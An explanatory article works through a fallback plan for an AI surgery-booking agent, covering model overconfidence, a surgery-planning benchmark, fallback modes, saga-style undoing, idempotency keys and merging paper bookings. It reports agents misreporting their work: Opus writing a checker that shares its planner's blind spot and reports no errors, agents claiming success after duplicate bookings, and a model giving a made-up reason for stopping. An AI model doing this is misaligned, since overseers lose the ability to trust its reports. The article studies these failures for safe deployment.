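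Asking the second copy to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. It also seemed to improve the ranking for Gemini and Claude, but not for GPT, though the sample was too small to confirm this. Asking during the task was less useful, because confidence usually fell as GPT and Claude worked, by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. An agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped would abandon many bookings that would have succeeded.

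Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, with and without a detail needed to identify the subject. A request for "Dr Lee" lacks the same kind of detail when a hospital has more than one. When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined in 34% of cases. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Across both versions, three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no phrase such as "I think" or "might". This matters in scheduling because patients and clerks often see only the model's wording. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the figures might improve with more reasoning.

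A model's confidence can even be higher when it is wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing a writer's age from a passage. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher on wrong answers. Where it was higher on wrong answers, sending only low-confidence answers to a person would miss the ones more likely to be wrong. The task is narrow and one of the models, GPT-4o, is old, but a hospital can't assume that confidence predicts accuracy for bookings just because it did for mathematics.

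The reasons a model gives for stopping aren't reliable either. One of GracefulRL's abstentions cites "the time allowed", although the problem set no time limit. Falling back may still have been the right decision, but a clerk who takes over should rely on the records rather than the model's explanation.

A hospital can test all this with practice bookings, including some with injected tool faults. If 97% of the bookings the agent rates as safe are right, and so are 96% of those it rates as doubtful, its confidence is almost useless for deciding which cases a person should see. The hospital would do better to choose them by something ordinary code can recognise, such as a request that matches two surgeons named Lee.

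## A fallback plan for a surgery-booking agent, worked through

A hospital can't count on a model to notice its own mistakes, so it needs a written plan for when the agent fails. A published surgery-planning task is a useful starting point because its rules resemble a real hospital's and agents have already broken some of them.

The task comes from *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 combinations of models and agent software on 107 planning tasks. In each, the agent reads a brief and several data files, writes a program that produces a plan, and submits the result. A validator that the agent can't see checks the hard constraints and scores the plan's quality from 0 to 1. A plan passes if it breaks no hard constraint and scores above 0.4. The best combination, which used GPT-5.4, passed 35.5% of all tasks and 20.6% of the hard ones.

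### How agents did on the surgery task

The surgery task is one of the hard ones. The agent must plan a week with 36 cases and 12 operating blocks, and either give each case a block and a starting time or defer it at a cost. Nobody knows exactly how long an operation will take, so the validator works out overtime, idle time and crowding in the recovery beds under 12 different scenarios. Li and colleagues describe four attempts:

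| Agent | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Two operations needed the same piece of equipment at the same time | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | No broken rules, and a cost 1.6% below the reference plan | 0.921 |
| GPT-5.4 | No broken rules | 0.843 |
| GPT-5.4 with guidance written by experts | No broken rules, but it opened one block fewer and risked much costlier overruns | 0.357 |

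Opus made the most instructive mistake. It scheduled two operations that needed the hospital's only robotic scope to start at the same minute of day 3, in different rooms. Its program limited how many times the scope was used each day and allowed for cleaning between operations in the same room, but never compared schedules across rooms. Opus also wrote a checker, which left out the same comparison and reported no errors. In another task, an agent's plan passed 516 of the agent's own checks but still exceeded a production limit.

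One success doesn't show that an agent will succeed again. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted each of the 34 hard tasks three times. It passed 11 at least once, but only one all three times. These models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may do better. The surgery task has no outages, so it doesn't test how an agent behaves when its model or calendar fails.

The plan below is an illustration that uses the task's rules. No hospital has tested it, and the staffing levels, times and thresholds are made up.

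### Step 1: turn each hazard into a rule

The hospital starts by listing what could hurt a patient. For each hazard, it writes a rule that must hold in every mode. In the worst mode, staff have no computers, so they also need a way to check each rule on paper.

| Hazard | Rule in every mode | Check on paper |
|---|---|---|
| A room has a booking but no surgeon | An operation counts as confirmed only when the room, surgeon, anaesthetist and equipment all show the same patient and time | The clerk ticks four boxes before writing the booking in ink |
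| Two rooms need the same equipment | At no moment do the operations using a type of equipment, including cleaning time, outnumber the units | A whiteboard has one row for each unit |
| A patient drops out of the schedule | Every patient has a date or a place on a named person's list | A second clerk counts the referrals against the bookings and the list |
| Somebody makes a case less urgent by mistake | Only a clinician may lower the urgency | The change needs a signature |
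| Routine operations fill the week | A routine booking can't take a slot that an urgent patient may need | The clerk marks reserved slots in red |
| A patient receives the wrong date | The confirmation copies the date from the finished booking | The clerk reads the date aloud from the whiteboard while phoning |

The third rule is the completeness rule from the radiotherapy example. It matters here because Opus and GPT-5.3-Codex each deferred two of the 36 patients. The benchmark only adds a penalty for each deferral, but in a hospital somebody still has to find each deferred patient a surgery date.

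People who didn't build the agent should write the validator from the rules, not from the agent's program. Otherwise the hospital could get a checker like Opus's, which approves exactly the mistakes the planner makes.

### Step 2: define the modes

| Mode | What it permits | Enter when | Leave when | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The agent books, moves and cancels routine operations. Clerks confirm urgent ones. | The staged return in Step 6 is complete | Any trigger below occurs | No limit, but staff practise another mode every month |
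| Agent proposes | The agent holds a slot for two hours, and a clerk confirms or rejects it | The validator rejects 3 of the last 20 bookings, a substitute model takes over, or the daily count shows an unexplained difference | Clerks accept 30 proposals in a row without changes | Five working days, since clerks who approve proposals all day may stop reading them closely |
| Conventional solver | A solver drafts the schedule from completed forms, and a clerk approves it | No model has worked for 30 minutes | A model answers five test calls in a row and passes a set of practice bookings | Three weeks, after which a manager reviews the backlog |
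| Last approved schedule frozen | Only a clinician may change the schedule, and only for an emergency. New requests go on the clerks' list. | Somebody suspects that the calendar or the validator is wrong | The calendar matches the last approved copy plus the logged changes | Four hours, or less if urgent patients would run out of time |
| Staff with a printed list | Clerks book by hand | The calendar is down, or the freeze has reached its limit | The calendar works and staff have merged the paper bookings | Three days, after which the hospital postpones routine surgery or sends patients elsewhere |

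The hospital doesn't have to go through the modes in order. If only the model has failed, the solver can take over, but the solver is useless if the calendar shows the wrong bookings. When nobody knows what is wrong, freezing the schedule is a sensible first move because it preserves the last plan a person approved.

The solver should also leave surgeries booked for the next 48 hours unchanged, since those patients have already arranged transport and time off. Some multi-step tasks in ORAgentBench have a similar rule, called a freeze window.

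Any senior nurse or manager on duty may switch to a more restrictive mode on suspicion alone. Switching back requires the exit test.

The calendar has to enforce the mode, because a faulty agent may not obey an instruction to stop. Each change of mode could get a new number, which every request must carry. The calendar would then reject any request that the agent sent before the switch but arrived after it.

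### Step 3: switch while people can still recover

In Simplex architecture terms, a booking office is in its recoverable region while it has enough free slots and staff time for people to book every urgent case by its deadline. The hospital has to switch to the fallback plan before it runs short of either.

To check the slots, the hospital counts the urgent patients whose deadlines fall on or before each day, and the suitable free slots up to that day. On a Monday morning, the count might look like this:

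| Deadline | Urgent patients without a date | Suitable free slots by then | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Thursday | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Friday | 7 | 10 | 3 |

Each row includes the patients and slots in the rows above it. Suppose the hospital wants at least one spare slot in every row, in case another urgent patient arrives. If the agent books a routine patient on Tuesday, every row loses one spare slot, leaving none in the Wednesday and Thursday rows. A Friday booking takes a spare slot from only the last row. The validator should therefore reject the Tuesday booking and accept the Friday one.

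So an agent can take the hospital out of the recoverable region by filling the week with routine operations, without making an obvious mistake. The check has to run before every routine booking, even when the agent seems to be working perfectly.

The count of free slots must also be separate for each kind of equipment and surgeon. Six free slots don't help a patient who needs the robotic scope if other operations are using it at all six times. When several requirements interact, the hospital can use the solver to find slots for all urgent patients together, rather than one at a time.

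A free slot in the afternoon may disappear if the morning's operations run late. Caserta, García Romero and Vaquero (2026), in *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling*, protect against this by adding a buffer to each operation's average duration. One version of the buffer is

*b* = *σ* × √((1 − *α*) / *α*),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the duration and *α* is the highest acceptable chance of an overrun. An operation that averages 120 minutes with a standard deviation of 20 would need a 40-minute buffer to keep that chance at or below 20%, and a 60-minute buffer for 10%. The formula works for any distribution with that average and standard deviation, so it often reserves more time than necessary. Their solver limits the waste by choosing *α* separately for each operation.

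Caserta and colleagues replayed ten schedules from a Madrid hospital. Compared with schedules based on average durations, theirs cut delays of more than 90 minutes by 97% and overtime by 42%. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, though. The 95th-percentile delay fell by about 620 minutes, so roughly one operation in 20 in the original schedules ran at least ten hours late. A real hospital would have cancelled or moved many of those operations during the day.

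Staff can run out of time to book patients while surgery slots are still open. Suppose that two clerks work until five on a Friday, each handles four requests an hour, and taking over from the agent takes 20 minutes. If twelve urgent patients need a date before the office closes, booking them will take the clerks an hour and a half after the takeover, so the latest time to switch seems to be ten past three.

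But four more urgent requests arrive every hour, and those patients can't wait until Monday either. If *U* patients are waiting, the clerks handle *r* requests an hour, *n* new urgent requests arrive each hour and the handover takes *h* hours, the clerks need

(*U* + *r* × *h*) / (*r* − *n*) = (12 + 8 × 1/3) / (8 − 4) ≈ 3.7 hours.

The latest time to switch is therefore twenty past one. A manager who forgot about the new arrivals would switch almost two hours too late.

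### Step 4: check that staff can carry the load

Suppose the booking office of a large hospital group receives 40 requests an hour to book, move or cancel operations, and four of them are urgent. The calendar fails at eight in the morning and comes back at noon. Six clerks work from the printed list and together handle 24 requests an hour. In four hours, 160 requests arrive and the clerks handle 96, so 64 are still waiting at noon.

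The order in which the clerks work doesn't change that total, but it determines who is waiting:

| | First come, first served | Urgent first |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent requests waiting at noon | About 6 | None, or one that has just arrived |
| Routine requests waiting at noon | About 58 | About 64 |
| Urgent requests that wait more than an hour | 10 of 16 | None |
| Longest wait for an urgent request | 2 hours 40 minutes | A few minutes |

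On a first-come basis, the queue grows by 16 requests an hour. A request that arrives *t* hours into the outage has 16*t* others ahead of it and waits 16*t*/24 hours. Requests that arrive more than an hour and a half into the outage, including ten of the 16 urgent ones, therefore wait more than an hour.

If the clerks take urgent requests first, those requests use only four of the 24 places an hour. One of the six clerks becomes free every two and a half minutes on average, so urgent patients hardly wait. Routine patients wait somewhat longer. With 20 places an hour left for them, the last one would wait about 3 hours 12 minutes instead of 2 hours 40 minutes.

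This works only if the urgency level is right and the clerks can see it. A request that arrives without one should go to the front until a clinician has looked at it. In a longer outage, routine patients also approach their deadlines. Each eight-hour day would add 128 requests to the backlog, so after a few days the clerks should sort all patients by the time left before their deadlines. Otherwise a patient who was routine on Monday could wait behind new urgent requests until their deadline has passed.

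### Step 5: repair a half-finished booking

When the agent fails partway through a booking, somebody has to finish the booking or undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, developed a method for this long before AI agents. They split a long database operation into short steps, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and give each step a compensating step that cancels its effect. If the operation fails after step *j*, the system runs

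*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

The whole sequence is called a saga. For a surgery booking, it could look like this:

| Step | If a later step fails |
|---|---|
| 1. Hold the room | Release this request's hold |
| 2. Hold the surgeon | Release the hold, and tell the surgeon if the diary has already sent an alert |
| 3. Hold the anaesthetist, the equipment and a bed | Release each hold |
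| 4. Confirm all the holds together | Cancel the booking and put the patient on the clerks' list |
| 5. Send the patient the date | Nothing can undo this, so a clerk has to phone |

When the agent compensates for a surgery booking, it must release only the holds that belong to that request, rather than restore an old copy of the calendar. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of an airline seat. Cancelling a reservation should subtract one from the current number of reservations, because writing back the earlier number would erase any that other customers made in the meantime.

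Finishing a partly made booking is sometimes better than undoing it. Suppose the agent holds the only room available before an urgent patient's deadline, then fails before it can reserve the surgeon. If the program releases the room, a routine patient could take it within minutes. It would be better to keep the hold and ask a clerk to finish the booking, which Garcia-Molina and Salem call forward recovery. If the booking were for a routine patient, the program could release the holds after half an hour.

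Similarly, when the agent changes a surgery date, it should secure the new slot before it gives up the old one, because someone else may take the old slot as soon as it is free.

### Let fixed code do the undoing

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism, which lets an agent undo its work, in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system with such a mechanism, STRATUS, which keeps a stack of completed actions that an "undo agent" can reverse.

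*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the job to ordinary code instead. The code logs every tool call. If a call fails, it retries, then looks for an alternative, and finally runs the compensating steps in reverse order. It also notifies the agent of what it has undone, so that the agent doesn't continue as if the earlier bookings still existed.

In the test most similar to surgery booking, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC handled this correctly in two of three runs, while the same kind of agent without RAC never did. With GPT-5.4, both failed all three times. These are too few runs to rank the methods. In these runs, RAC relied on a language model to work out which action cancels which, so a hospital should write down those pairs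 itself.

RAC assumes that a tool has no side effects if it can't find a compensating step for it, which is more worrying for hospitals. A text message to a patient has no compensating step, so RAC would treat it as harmless even though it is hard to take back. A hospital's agent should instead stop and wait for a person whenever it has no listed way to undo an action.

Other systems may also have acted on the booking. If a separate agent has assigned the patient a ward bed, cancelling the operation leaves the bed reserved for a patient who is no longer coming. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with others when their actions overlap.

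### Keys that stop a retry from booking twice

Suppose the agent sends the calendar a request to book a room and gets no reply. The request may have been lost or delayed, or the calendar may have made the booking and the reply was lost. If the agent checks the calendar and finds no booking, it still can't tell whether the request was lost or delayed. If it sends a second request and the first then arrives, the patient may be booked into two rooms.

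*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026; not the Li who led ORAgentBench) tested nine recent models on this problem, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The tasks involved simulated billing, email and similar services, not hospitals. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked first and created a duplicate in just 0.5% of cases. When the request was still on its way, they created one in 56%. In 90% of all runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

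Waiting longer before checking helps only if the hospital knows how late a request can arrive. In a test with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

A better solution is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same each time the agent repeats a request. The calendar acts on each key once and returns the original result if it receives the key again. When Li allowed keys for every action that could create a duplicate, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because the agent sent the original request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end.

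Ordinary code should therefore create the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a block of time. That could fail in a hospital, because the key would change if a second model or a clerk took over, or if a retry fell in the next block of time. A key built from the booking request's number would be safer. For example, "4417-room-1" could mean the first room booking for request 4417. If the patient later asks for another date, the key becomes "4417-room-2".

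The calendar must save the key together with the booking. A log on the agent's side isn't enough, as *Agent libOS* (2026) points out, because it can't show what the other system did. The calendar must also keep the key long enough. The default in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) is 24 hours, so a retry after a two-day outage could make a second booking. A hospital could keep each key until the day after the operation.

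If the calendar doesn't accept keys, the agent should at least ask for a particular slot. If it repeats a request for room 3 on Thursday at nine, the repeat will normally fail because the room is already taken, whereas repeating a request for "the next free room" could easily book a second room.

### Why the message goes last

A confirmation message can lead a patient to arrange time off work or stop taking a blood thinner. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are. It puts a message to an outsider in the least reversible class, even if the sender can delete it, because the recipient may already have read it.

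The final step in a saga doesn't need a compensating step, because no later step can fail. It is therefore a good place for an action that can't be undone, such as sending the message to the patient. If the agent sent that message before reserving the surgeon, it could promise the patient an operation that no surgeon was available to perform.

Sending the message last carries a smaller risk, which is that the agent fails before sending it and the patient has a valid booking she doesn't know about. The validator should look for confirmed bookings without a delivered message and put those patients on a list for a clerk to phone.

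### Step 6: merge the paper bookings

When the calendar comes back at noon, it still lacks everything the clerks wrote down that morning. The agent must not resume booking until the clerks have entered their notes, or it will offer patients slots that are already taken.

The clerks need the last printout from before the outage, the current calendar, and the paper bookings. They can compare the other two with the printout to see whether each change was made in the calendar or on paper.

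| Patient | Printout | Calendar now | Paper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Thursday 9:00 | Thursday 9:00 | Friday 11:00 | Friday 11:00, because only the paper changed |
| B | Thursday 13:00 | Cancelled | Thursday 13:00 | Cancelled, because only the calendar changed |
| C | No date | Wednesday 10:00 | Thursday 14:00 | A clerk decides, because both changed |

Without the printout, nobody could tell whether patient B's operation was first booked on paper or was already in the schedule. A surgeon's secretary might have cancelled it between the printout and the calendar failure. In patient C's case, the agent's last request may have reached the calendar late. The clerk should normally keep the date the patient was told, provided it still meets the rules.

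Programmers call this a three-way merge. Waghmare and Sufi tested it on small text files that an agent and then a person had edited. Restoring the old file erased the person's work. The three-way merge kept that work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and set overlapping edits aside.

Schedules can conflict even when no patient has two dates. Suppose patient A is moved to Friday at eleven in room 2 on the paper schedule, and another patient is moved to the same time in room 3 on the calendar. Each patient changed in only one place, so the merge accepts both changes. But if both patients need the robotic scope, the merged schedule double-books it, repeating Opus's mistake. The validator must check the whole merged schedule before anyone uses it.

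Merging the morning's 96 requests takes nearly five hours of work if each one takes three minutes to enter. One clerk should stay on urgent requests, so the other five need about an hour. About 36 more routine requests arrive in that hour, which brings the backlog to 100. When the agent starts proposing bookings again, a clerk might need five minutes to check each one, so the six clerks could handle 72 requests an hour. With 40 new requests still arriving each hour, the backlog shrinks by 32 an hour and takes just over three hours to clear. The office therefore needs about four hours to return to normal after a four-hour outage.

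### Give the agent its powers back in stages

Returning all of the agent's powers at once would be risky, since the fault may still be there. The hospital can return them in order of how easily staff could reverse a mistake:

1. The agent proposes bookings and holds slots. Clerks confirm them.
2. It confirms routine bookings alone.
3. It moves routine operations.
4. It cancels routine operations.

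Moving and cancelling come late because they take away a slot the patient already has, and if that was a mistake, another patient may get the slot before anyone notices.

Under the table of modes, the agent needs 30 accepted proposals in a row before it acts alone. If a fault spoils one booking in ten, the chance that it shows up within those 30 proposals is 96%. If it spoils one in 100, the chance is only 26%, so the daily count and the validator have to keep running after the agent goes back to acting alone.

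The hospital also has to decide for itself which actions are easy to reverse. A reviewer, with help from an AI system, rated 148 actions in Waghmare and Sufi's list, and only 75 of the ratings matched the existing ones. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen the change and who had the authority to reverse it. The hospital's clerks will know these details better than a software supplier would.

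### Objections to the plan

The rules may be incomplete. In ORAgentBench, Li and colleagues traced 54.8% of unsuccessful attempts to how the agent had modelled the problem, which included missing or misreading a rule. The benchmark's hidden validator contained all the rules, but a hospital's will contain only those its staff have written down. If they forget to record that one surgeon never operates after a night on call, the agent, the solver and the validator will all make the same mistake. Clerks booking by hand might be the only ones to avoid it. The hospital can reduce this risk by asking the clerks to explain every proposal they reject and turning the explanations into rules, but it can never be sure the list is complete.

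More modes bring more ways to fail. Five modes allow 20 possible switches between them, and staff would have to test each one they intend to use. Amazon's case against fallbacks that rarely run applies to these modes and switches. A hospital that plans only 36 operations a week could reasonably do without the solver, because people can plan that many by hand. It could manage with three modes: the agent acts, the schedule is frozen, or staff work from a printed list. The solver and the proposal stage make more sense for a hospital group with hundreds of requests a day.

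The hardest objection to answer is that the hospital may not have enough clerks. The plan assumes six, but a hospital that bought the agent to save money may have kept only three. They could handle 12 requests an hour, so a four-hour outage would leave 112 waiting instead of 64. Urgent patients would still be safe, because they account for only four requests an hour. With a single clerk, urgent requests would arrive as fast as the clerk could handle them, and the queue might never clear after a busy spell. This office therefore needs at least two clerks who can book surgery by hand and drop their other work at once. If the hospital can't guarantee that at night or at weekends, it should restrict the agent during those hours to holding slots for a clerk to confirm in the morning, and send urgent requests straight to the on-call surgical team.
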